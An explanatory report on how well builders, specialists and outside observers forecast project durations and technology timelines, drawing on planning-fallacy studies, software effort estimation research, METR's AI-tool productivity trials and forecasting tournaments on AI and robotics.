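Observers see most robots on video. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, studied how repeatedly watching a skill affects people's confidence in their own ability to perform it, rather than in a machine's. Participants watched a short clip of someone performing a skill, either once or 20 times, without practising, and then predicted how well they would do. In two of the three experiments, the same people made the predictions and attempted the skill. In the darts experiment, one group predicted and another threw.

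| Skill | Predicted after 1 viewing | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 1 | Actual after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing one dart, out of 100 points | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalking, rated from 1 to 10 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze with reversed controls, out of 100% | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

Watching 20 times raised people's predictions in all three experiments but didn't measurably improve their performances. People who had seen the moonwalk only once predicted their ratings fairly well.

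Two further experiments used the trick of pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. Among 1,003 people online, watching it for a minute instead of five seconds raised their confidence that they could do it. Spending the extra time reading instructions, or just waiting, made no clear difference. In the second experiment, Kardas and O'Brien cropped the video so that viewers saw the cloth come away but not the performer. Watching that version 20 times no longer made people feel significantly more skilled, so the illusion seems to depend on being able to follow the performer's movements.

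Briefly handling the equipment for a task can make people feel they learned less from watching it. At a museum in Chicago, 145 visitors watched a man juggle three bowling pins 20 times and rated how much they had learned. Some then held the pins for a minute without juggling them, and their average rating fell from 3.1 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale. Others spent the minute writing an explanation of how the man juggled, or reading the pins' weight and measurements, and their ratings hardly changed.

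This supports a modest version of the claim that only people who have handled a thing know how hard it is. A minute of contact lowered people's ratings, which 20 viewings and a list of measurements had not done. But Kardas and O'Brien didn't have the visitors juggle afterwards, so it isn't certain that the lower ratings were more accurate. If a minute is enough, an observer might also get much of the benefit of a career working on robot hands from an afternoon with one.

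Someone who thinks "I could do that" may not also think "they will have it working by 2030", but some evidence suggests that watching affects how people judge others. People who have seen a skill performed successfully 20 times judge another person's failed attempt more harshly than people who have seen it once, and trying the skill themselves makes them less harsh. An observer who has watched many polished demonstrations could become unfairly impatient with a laboratory whose robot keeps dropping the shirt, though nobody in these experiments predicted a date for anything.

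### Understanding how it works

People also overrate how well they understand machines and other things they haven't built. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. People often discover that they know less than they thought when they have to explain how something works. An observer can try this by writing down how a robot finds the edge of a crumpled towel and noting which steps they can't explain.

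The museum visitors who wrote about juggling didn't become less confident, though they had done a similar exercise. This may be because they could describe the sequence of throws quite well but didn't know how a heavy pin feels in the hand. Writing an explanation can show people the gaps in their account of a mechanism, but it may not show them that they lack the kind of tacit knowledge Collins found in the laser laboratories.

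Specialists have the illusion too. *The Curse of Expertise*, a paper on how well people judge their ability to explain things, reports that people with more education judged themselves accurately on generally familiar topics. But they were overconfident about topics from their own college major, and realized this when they tried to give a full explanation. A roboticist might likewise feel that she understands a neighbouring part of her field because she once took a course in it. She has more chances to discover what she misunderstands about the parts she works on than a graduate has with their major, because she sees whether the robot works.

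### Remembering past tasks as shorter than they were

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie argued in 2005 that consulting past experience may not correct the planning fallacy. On their account, people already think about how long earlier tasks took, but remember them as quicker than they were.

Two of the three later tested the idea with origami. They had 45 students take off their watches and fold three paper rabbits each, an unfamiliar task. Students who estimated the time beforehand overestimated it, giving a median of 20 minutes when they took 11. Those who estimated it afterwards underestimated it, giving a median of 10 minutes when they had taken 13.5.

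A second experiment, with 544 students, tested whether remembering a task as shorter than it was carried over to predictions about the next one. After some practice, students estimated either how long the folding had taken or how long three more rabbits would take. Those who had folded three rabbits underestimated in both cases, by similar amounts. A little experience had shifted predictions from too long to too short.

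If builders' memories work like this, finishing ten projects won't correct a builder's forecasts, because she will remember each one as shorter than it was. Dated records would be more useful, and an observer who looks them up could know better than the builder how long her last robot took to build.

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this. In Thomas, Newstead and Handley's *Exploring the time prediction process* (2003), people consistently overestimated how long they would need for an easy version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. Some experience beforehand made their predictions more accurate. Experience may lower people's estimates in both cases, bringing some closer to the truth and making others too low.

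How a task ended also affects how long people think it took. *Subjective duration assessment*, which uses time estimates to measure how hard software is to use, cites earlier studies in which people underestimated the length of tasks they had completed and overestimated the length of engaging tasks that were interrupted. A roboticist might therefore remember a successful project as shorter than it was and a cancelled one as longer.

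Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie's 2005 review of 35 tasks also found that people underestimated how long a task would take more often when the task was longer. They did so for 10 of the 18 tasks that took less than an hour, 3 of the 4 that took between about two and seventeen hours, and 11 of the 13 that took between one day and eight weeks. The tasks differed in many ways besides length, but the trend gives no reason to expect that the bias disappears on long projects.

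The origami students estimated minutes of work, while Buehler's students predicted a finishing date. The computer tutorial took about an hour, but the average student finished it almost a week after getting it, having spent most of that week on other things. So a builder who remembered exactly how many hours her last gripper took could still be wrong about which month the next one will work.

### From an essay to a robot

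The tasks in these experiments were all what Armstrong and Sotala call grind rather than insight, because no participant had to invent anything. Other students had finished theses before, and the phones could already store voicemail. The uncertainty was about when a particular person would finish work that others had done many times.

Among students whose coursework had a deadline, the correlation between the deadline and the finishing date was 0.82, but their own predictions followed the deadline only weakly. A deadline can get most students to finish an essay on time, but setting a launch date for a robot won't produce a missing idea, and milestones for the whole field usually have no deadline.

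There is no reason to trust any one multiplier for correcting a ten-year robotics forecast, because the multiplier varies so much even among students' projects lasting days or weeks. Students took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted to finish their theses, and applying that multiplier would turn a roboticist's ten years into sixteen. The same calculation gives about 1.8 for coursework and 1.2 for the projects that students predicted while thinking aloud.

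The findings should apply best to the later stages of a robot's development, where most of the work is probably laborious and routine. Professional engineers have shown the same optimism about such work. In a 1970 study cited by Buehler and colleagues, engineers consistently underestimated how long overhauls of power station equipment would take.

If a first demonstration depends on a new idea, the builder can't estimate from memory how long that idea will take to arrive, and an observer can't look it up.

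It also isn't clear whether a roboticist forecasting her whole field counts as an actor or an observer. Other teams will do most of the work, and she can judge their delays with the same detachment as the students who predicted when a stranger would finish his homework. But those students had nothing to gain if the stranger finished early, while she may have spent twenty years hoping that someone in her field succeeds.

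## Engineers' estimates of their own projects

Professional engineers estimate how long work will take as part of their jobs, and their employers often record how long it really took. Much of the research on these estimates concerns software. A developer who estimates a change to a program she maintains knows the work about as well as anyone can, so the records show how well people with hands-on experience predict their own projects. Few of the records include an outsider's estimate of the same job. Researchers have more often compared developers' estimates with those from formulas based on past projects, which are a kind of outside view.

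### How far software projects run over

In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen compared ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002. Between 60% and 80% of projects took more effort or time than planned, and a typical overrun was 30% to 40%.

In 1994 the Standish Group, a consultancy, reported a more famous and much higher figure, an average cost overrun of 89%. Moløkken and Jørgensen doubt it, partly because the company refused to explain how it chose its projects, calling this a business secret. Its questionnaire also seems to have had no separate answer for projects that finished ahead of plan. The lower figure has weaknesses too, since it relies largely on managers' own reports and none of the surveys behind it took a random sample.

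In *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen (2014) put the average overrun at about 30% and thought the accuracy of estimates had changed little since the 1980s.

Bad judgement and the way clients choose companies can both cause overruns. Jørgensen found that developers underestimate mainly when companies compete on price, and that they don't tend to do so on in-house projects. Suppose five companies honestly estimate the same job, and some guess too high and others too low. A client who picks the cheapest will usually pick a company that guessed too low, so the job will run over even if the five estimates were right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. It could also affect investors who back the robotics start-up with the shortest schedule.

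A company's published date may be a bid or a plan rather than a forecast. A bid has to be low enough to win the work, and a plan may be tight to motivate the team, so either can differ from the time the engineers think most likely. Jørgensen reports in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* that software companies frequently don't distinguish between bids, plans and forecasts. A robot maker's launch date may therefore reflect its sales pitch rather than what its engineers expect.

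### Developers against formulas

That review, from 2004, covers fifteen studies that compared expert judgement with formal models. A formal model is a formula that calculates effort from features of a project such as the expected size of the program. Five studies favoured the experts, five favoured the models and five found no difference.

Whether experts or models estimated more accurately depended heavily on how researchers set up the comparison. In four experiments, researchers had not adjusted the model to the company whose projects it was estimating, and the experts were more accurate in all four. In four others, researchers had adjusted the models, which did at least as well as the experts. But students served as the experts in three of those, and in the fourth, professionals worked from information in an unfamiliar format. In *Estimation of Software Development Work Effort*, Jorgensen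 (2007) later reviewed sixteen studies and found experts more accurate on average in ten.

This is a good result for the developers, because simple formulas usually match or beat experts in fields such as clinical psychology. Jørgensen gives two reasons for it: the software models are poor, and developers know things the models leave out. For example, a project leader may know that one programmer always polishes his work well beyond what the customer wants. A roboticist knows the same sort of thing about her own laboratory, but much less about a rival's.

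Even so, two studies of real projects suggested that using a model reduced the risk of very large overruns. Models may be no better than human judgment on a typical project but less affected by enthusiasm.

The evidence for this is thin. According to Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024), most academic research on the subject uses very small datasets, and Jørgensen is the only person doing good work. Several of the fifteen studies involved only one project or one expert.

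### Does skill or experience help?

Experience seems to do little to improve developers' estimates of their own work. Jørgensen's review cites two studies in which more experienced people were no more accurate. In one, researchers interviewed 54 software maintainers before and after a task. Those who knew the application ran into fewer problems, but they didn't predict their own work any better. A simple statistical formula also predicted the problems better than maintainers with long experience did.

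Slow feedback is a likely reason. A developer may wait months to find out whether an estimate was right, and many companies never tell their developers. Even hearing that an estimate was 30% too low doesn't seem to make the next one more accurate, though it does help people judge how uncertain their estimates are.

In studies from some other fields, people who know a subject well forecast it better. Jørgensen noticed that those forecasters had no part in the events they were judging, and suggested that expertise may improve accuracy mainly when the estimator isn't involved. He also mentions an unpublished comparison of sixty software tasks in which developers were somewhat more optimistic about their own work than about other people's. His *Regression Models of Software Development Effort Estimation Accuracy and Bias* examined 49 tasks at one organisation and found that developers' estimates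 were less accurate than project leaders'. If his suggestion about involvement is right, a roboticist's experience could help her more in forecasting a rival's robot than her own, although she will also know less about the rival.

*Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill* (Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl, 2019) measured programming skill, which is distinct from experience, in 104 professional developers from companies in Poland and Ukraine. The developers estimated the effort for four larger jobs, each a new system, and five smaller ones, most of them changes to existing code. They then did the five smaller jobs as the skill test.

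| Measured programming skill | Typical estimate, larger jobs | Typical estimate, smaller jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 43 hours | 278 minutes |
| Second quarter | 95 hours | 143 minutes |
| Third quarter | 107 hours | 128 minutes |
| Highest quarter | 66 hours | 112 minutes |

The least skilled developers gave the lowest estimates for the larger jobs and the highest for the smaller ones. They estimated that a larger job would take about nine times as much work as a smaller one, while the other three groups estimated 35 to 50 times as much. The least skilled developers apparently had trouble telling big jobs from small ones, which fits the idea that competence helps people judge relative difficulty.

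Beyond that basic competence, more skill didn't steadily improve the estimates. Nearly everyone greatly overestimated the small jobs. For a change to a coffee machine's program, the median estimate was two hours, but developers who made the change correctly took a median of eight minutes. One of the larger jobs was a web system that six other companies had already built. They had taken between 29 and 527 hours, with a median of 215, so no single estimate could have been right for all of them. The most skilled group typically estimated 58 hours and the third quarter 98. Perhaps the best programmers would have been that fast, but nobody in the study built the system.

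Jørgensen and colleagues also found a correlation of only about 0.3 between years of experience and programming skill. They didn't test whether more experienced programmers estimated more accurately, so the study isn't evidence against the earlier finding that experience helps little.

Developers are also too sure of their estimates. Jørgensen's 2004 review describes students whose 90% confidence ranges contained the true figure 60% of the time. On several industrial projects, the true figure fell between the minimum and maximum estimates less than half the time. One remedy is to set the range by a fixed rule, such as from half the estimate to double it, and then ask the developer how likely the true figure is to fall inside. In a test on maintenance tasks, this substantially improved calibration. If a roboticist says that a product is six years away, an interviewer could similarly ask how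 likely it is to arrive in three to twelve years.

### METR's trial of AI tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. The experiment tested how AI tools affected experienced programmers' speed and included outsiders' forecasts.

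METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years. The developers listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running the Claude models of early 2025. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they completed 246 jobs averaging two hours each.

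Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. They received a detailed description of the experiment and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate answer. In this report's terms, the economists were observers. The machine learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, were adjacent experts because they knew the technology but not these programs. The developers had built the programs and used the AI tools, but hadn't built the tools.

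The next table converts each group's average answer into minutes, for a job that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |

The developers and both outside groups predicted that AI would save time, but it slowed the developers down. The developers' forecast was the closest of the three. With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%.

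The developers' estimate after the study is more surprising, because by then they had done the work. They still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but the times they had reported for each job, which the trial used as its measure, showed a slowdown. As with the origami rabbits, written records corrected people's poor sense of the time they had spent.

The developers could have missed this because each did each job only once, with AI or without, and never saw how long the same job would have taken the other way. A roboticist who adopts a new training method for her robot has the same problem if she never repeats the project with the old method.

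The developers still predicted fairly well which jobs would take longest, although they misjudged how AI would affect completion times overall. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without.

The developers' expertise may have contributed to the slowdown. AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best, and several complained that the tools lacked their unwritten knowledge of the code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and repairing its work. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might well have saved time for people working on small new programs or in unfamiliar code.

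### What the 2026 follow-up changes

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, and the new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

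METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, and these were probably the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

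METR now thinks it likely that AI tools were speeding developers up by early 2026, probably by more than its raw figures suggest. The 19% slowdown therefore describes the tools of early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to later ones. The follow-up doesn't change the finding that developers misjudged their own speed in the first trial. The outsiders' prediction of a nearly 40% speedup was badly wrong for the spring of 2025, but it may prove correct for later tools.

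Self-reports remain hard to trust. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code produced at the AI company Anthropic to argue that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output, but some of his colleagues dispute this.

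### Reference class forecasting

If engineers' estimates, like Ana's forecasts, are informative but lean in one direction, correcting the lean should improve them. Kahneman and Tversky proposed an early method. A forecaster starts from the average result for similar past cases, then moves towards her own estimate, but only as far as such estimates have deserved in the past:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = \text{class average} + r \times (\text{own estimate} - \text{class average})$$

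Here $r$ is the correlation between estimates of this kind and actual outcomes. The forecaster ignores her own estimate if $r$ is 0 and keeps it unchanged if $r$ is 1. Suppose similar robots took 40 months on average, a team estimates 24, and $r$ is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 40 + 0.6 × (24 − 40), or about 30 months.

That formula allows for the limited information in the team's estimate, but it doesn't fully correct for habitual optimism. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies overruns on large infrastructure projects, developed a version that does, called *reference class forecasting*. It compares past estimates with past results and adjusts the new estimate accordingly.

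In a hypothetical example, a robotics team has a reliable prototype of a shelf-stocking machine and estimates that putting it on sale will take 24 months.

1. The team looks for past projects that resemble its own and were at the same stage when somebody estimated them. It finds ten.
2. For each one, it divides the actual time by the estimated time. In order, the ratios are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.1, 2.6 and 3.4. The median is 1.4, and eight of the ten are no higher than 2.1.
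3. It decides how much risk of being late it can accept, and multiplies its own estimate by the matching ratio:

$$24 \times 1.4 \approx 34 \text{ months} \qquad\qquad 24 \times 2.1 \approx 50 \text{ months}$$

If this project is like the others, it has a 50% chance of finishing within 34 months and an 80% chance of finishing within 50. A manager might use 34 months for internal planning but promise 50 to a customer who has to close a warehouse on the day the robots arrive. The project has about a 20% chance of finishing within the team's original estimate of 24 months, since only two of the ten projects finished within their estimates.

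The team has to arrive at its 24-month estimate the same way the earlier teams arrived at theirs. If the engineers know about the multiplier and add six months for safety, they will correct for the same optimism twice.

Cancelled projects can also distort the calculation, because they have no final ratio and are easily left out of the records. Suppose the team had overlooked two similar projects that never reached the market. With those included, only eight of twelve projects finished within 2.1 times their estimates, and the estimated chance of finishing within 50 months falls from 80% to 67%.

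### Does the correction work?

Jørgensen considers it well supported that software estimates improve when a company can compare a project with similar past ones. In one experiment from his 2004 review, 25 students estimated the effort for 19 projects. The estimates were best when people chose the most similar past project and a simple formula then adjusted for the difference in size. People chose similar projects well but were bad at adjusting for size. This suggests that the builder should choose the reference class and a formula should make the adjustment.

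In another study, however, 14 student teams developed the same software, and those that used a database of past projects estimated no more accurately than the rest. Companies that rely on personal memory do tend to have larger overruns than those with documented records, but they may differ in other ways. These studies were about the effort needed for software projects, so they can't show that the method would improve a ten-year forecast about robots.

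Mistakes can also take longer to correct in hardware than in software, where a programmer can try again the same afternoon. A robotics team may wait weeks for a new part and then find that it doesn't fit. So the 30% average from software is a poor substitute for records of robotics projects, even if engineers are equally optimistic in both fields.

### A machine with no obvious reference class

The method is hardest to use on a new kind of machine, because it is unclear which past projects to compare it with. A home humanoid resembles an industrial robot arm in its motors, a driverless car in having to cope with people, and a dishwasher in what customers will tolerate. To use invented figures, a team's 24-month estimate would become 29 months if past robot-arm projects took a median of 1.2 times as long as estimated, but 60 months if the median for past consumer robots was 2.5. A real team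 could face a choice as wide as this, and an enthusiast will find good reasons to prefer the robot arms, which give the shorter estimate.

Formal models have the same weakness. Jørgensen expects them to do worse when the data behind them includes no similar projects. He lists very large software projects among those that nobody yet knows how to estimate accurately, partly because there is so little relevant history. The lack of a reference class is no reason to trust the builder's own estimate, since she has no experience with such a machine either.

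A team can partly address this by showing the result for several plausible classes and treating the spread as part of the uncertainty. It can also divide the project into stages. Perhaps nobody has made a robot that dresses a frail person, but many companies have tested a machine for safety, set up a production line and trained people to make repairs. The team could apply past ratios to those stages and admit that it has no ratio for the part that depends on a new idea.

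The method requires both past teams' estimates and the time their projects took. A company may have those figures in its files, but an outsider often has only the launch dates the company announced. For a milestone that any laboratory in the world might reach, there is no single team's estimate to multiply. The nearest equivalent is a record of how earlier forecasts about the whole field compared with what happened.

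## Forecasting tournaments that compare specialists with generalists

Forecasting tournaments keep dated records of this kind, but most of the specialists who take part study their subject and don't build anything. The results therefore mainly show how much forecasters benefit from subject knowledge rather than from experience building things.

### Expert Political Judgment

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for forecasts in the 1980s. By 2003 he had about 82,000 probabilities from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On a typical question, experts divided 100% among three possible futures for a country, such as its economic growth rising, falling or staying about the same.

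Tetlock asked experts about their own specialty and about places they knew less well. On average, specialists were no more accurate than experts from other fields, whom he called dilettantes. Neither group did much better than someone who gave each of the three possible outcomes an equal chance. Berkeley undergraduates who had read only a short factual summary did clearly worse than both groups, so knowledge helped, but only up to roughly the level of an attentive newspaper reader.

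In Tetlock's research, simple statistical rules, such as predicting that a country's recent trend will continue, beat both specialists and nonspecialists. More elaborate statistical models did even better. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) recounts that experts who drew on many theories beat those who relied on one. A roboticist devoted to a single way of controlling robots might also predict less accurately, though Tetlock didn't study engineers.

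These results may not apply directly to engineering. Tetlock was comparing two kinds of observer, since even an expert on the Soviet economy had never run an economy. If nobody can forecast long-term political events, as Kahneman and Klein believe, specialists have no chance to show an advantage there, but parts of engineering are more regular. IFP concedes that in very technical fields, such as research mathematics, people without training may not even understand the question.

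The success of simple rules may carry over to robotics better. If a robot's success rate has risen steadily for years, an observer can extend the trend as easily as a builder can. This method doesn't work for tasks that no robot has ever done, because they have no trend to extend.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock then looked for people who could forecast well. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in forecasting world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead one of the five teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year they called the most accurate 2% of the volunteers "superforecasters" and had them work together in small groups.

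The superforecasters stayed accurate in later years, which suggests that they had skill and weren't just lucky. In 2015 Mellers and colleagues reported that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary volunteers could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Pooling people's forecasts made them more accurate still. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for superforecasters' pooled forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters, so the superforecasters' score was about 25% lower. (The project often used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so these figures may not be comparable with Ana's and Ben's.)

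These results compare generalists with other generalists, so they don't show how either group would do against specialists. They also provide little evidence about robotics timelines, because a long forecast in such a tournament covers 300 days, which is a short time in the development of a household robot.

### Do top forecasters beat specialists?

Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, reviewed all the studies they could find on whether gifted amateurs beat experts, as many people had concluded from the project. Few studies had compared forecasters with experts, and in the one they considered best, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. They were 99% confident that forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that forecasters beat simple statistical models.

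A literature search found only one study, then unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. On 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the experts, and experts who were also experienced forecasters were the most accurate. The experts had all chosen to take up forecasting, so they may have been better at it than most people in their field. If the result holds for robotics, the best people to ask would be robot builders who have practised forecasting and seen their scores.

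Warren Hatch, who runs Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, objected that most of the studies in the review didn't include superforecasters. He would rather combine forecasters and experts than choose between them. Leech and Yagudin put only a 40% chance on specialists having a larger advantage in a complex technical field such as machine learning.

### The 30% lead over intelligence analysts

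The most famous evidence that gifted amateurs can forecast better than specialists is the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read secret reports. Washington Post columnist David Ignatius published a version of this claim in November 2013 and attributed it to a participant in the project.

People usually cite a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and his colleagues. It used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014 to compare Good Judgment's forecasts with those of a prediction market for intelligence staff, in which people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. Good Judgment's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment. Ignatius can't have relied on the finished study, because fewer than a fifth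 of the questions had closed when his column appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler don't know what he had seen.

Superforecasters made up only a small part of the winning side, because the method also used forecasts from ordinary volunteers. Some of the project's researchers still wrote in 2017 that superforecasters had beaten the analysts by roughly 30%. Leech and Yagudin made the same mistake in their review and corrected it after readers objected.

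Good Judgment also had a better way of pooling forecasts. Its algorithm gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the result towards 0 or 100%, which forecasters call extremising. A common formula is

$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

Here $p$ is the pooled probability, and a value of $a$ above 1 makes it more extreme. If $p$ is 70% and $a$ is 2, the result is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. This adjustment makes sense when people have reached 70% from different evidence, since someone who had all the evidence would probably be more confident than any of them.

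The size of Good Judgment's lead depended heavily on how it pooled its forecasts.

| How Good Judgment pooled its forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Its best algorithm | 34.7% better |
| A prediction market | About 10% better, which could be chance |
| A plain average | Notably worse |

The fairest comparison is between the analysts' market and the generalists' market, and it gives no clear winner. Even in this comparison, the analysts may not have been answering questions in their own fields. One reader of Leech and Yagudin's review pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble.

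Inside information can also make a large difference. American intelligence began warning in early December 2021 that Russia might invade Ukraine. According to IFP, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, didn't put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022. People who build robots have inside information too, but it probably helps them more in predicting their own next launch than what the whole field will do in ten years.

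### Experts and superforecasters on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which included questions about technology. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants refined their forecasts in teams over four months and could win prizes for good explanations.

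By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI systems achieved | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
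| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but the experts gave the four outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. These results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. The tournament also had few AI specialists. Only five forecast when a well-known philosopher would declare that human-level AI existed, and nine gave a date for a less demanding kind of advanced AI.

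Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, though it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

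Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both subjects. Their forecasts were more accurate on AI benchmarks but less accurate on equipment that somebody has to build, pay for and install. Robots depend on both learned software and physical equipment. The first demonstration of a new robot skill may resemble progress on an AI benchmark, while wide deployment may be more like building hydrogen plants. If so, specialists might predict demonstrations better than generalists but deployment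 worse, although two climate questions are very little evidence.

In a smaller set of AI forecasts, specialists seem to have learned more from their mistakes. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low at first. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters were still guessing too low. This fits the idea that clear feedback after a year helps most when the forecaster understands why the result was surprising.

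Short-term accuracy doesn't show whose forecasts of the distant future to believe. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. The most accurate forecasters agreed with each other about those risks no more than the rest did.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the institute has also run a standing panel that answers new questions about AI roughly every month. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

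Staff who develop language models are builders when the question is about language models, so the panel could show whether building affects people's forecasts. In the first three rounds, the forecasts of industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists did not differ systematically. This doesn't show that the groups were equally accurate, and the industry group may include people who don't build anything. Most of the industry staff would be adjacent experts on a question about robots.

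Murphy and colleagues report that heads of AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, while most of the panel expected it later. This is the pattern expected from MacKenzie's certainty trough, with executives surer than engineers. It could also arise because executives have investors to impress, or because the most optimistic people start companies.

The panel's early forecasts of AI abilities have again tended to be too low. In a round held in November and December 2025, the median expert expected AI systems to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the round closed. A reader replied that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models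 had solved three between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looked, but the experts had still expected that score to take about five years.

In April and May 2026 the panel predicted the longest software tasks that any AI system would complete 80% of the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The record when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these median answers.

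| | Longest tasks by the end of 2026 | Year by which eight-hour tasks have a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and came close to those of the superforecasters and experts. AI companies have released stronger models since, so all three medians will probably be too low. The superforecasters, who in 2022 underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts do.

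### Driverless taxis and robots

None of these scored questions was about robots. The panel has forecast what share of American ride-hailing trips will be in driverless cars in 2027 and 2030, but neither forecast can be scored yet. The median expert predicted 7.3% for 2027 and 20% for 2030, up from about 0.27% at the end of 2024.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave lower figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He looked at how other technologies had spread and assumed that the share would double every year:

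$$0.27\% \times 2^3 \approx 2.2\% \text{ in 2027} \qquad\qquad 0.27\% \times 2^6 \approx 17.3\% \text{ in 2030}$$

The share would have to triple every year until 2027 to reach the experts' 7.3%. Mayland suspected that the experts had given too little attention to regulations and the work of expanding from city to city. He is only one superforecaster, but the disagreement resembles the one over climate technology, where specialists expected new equipment to spread faster than generalists did.

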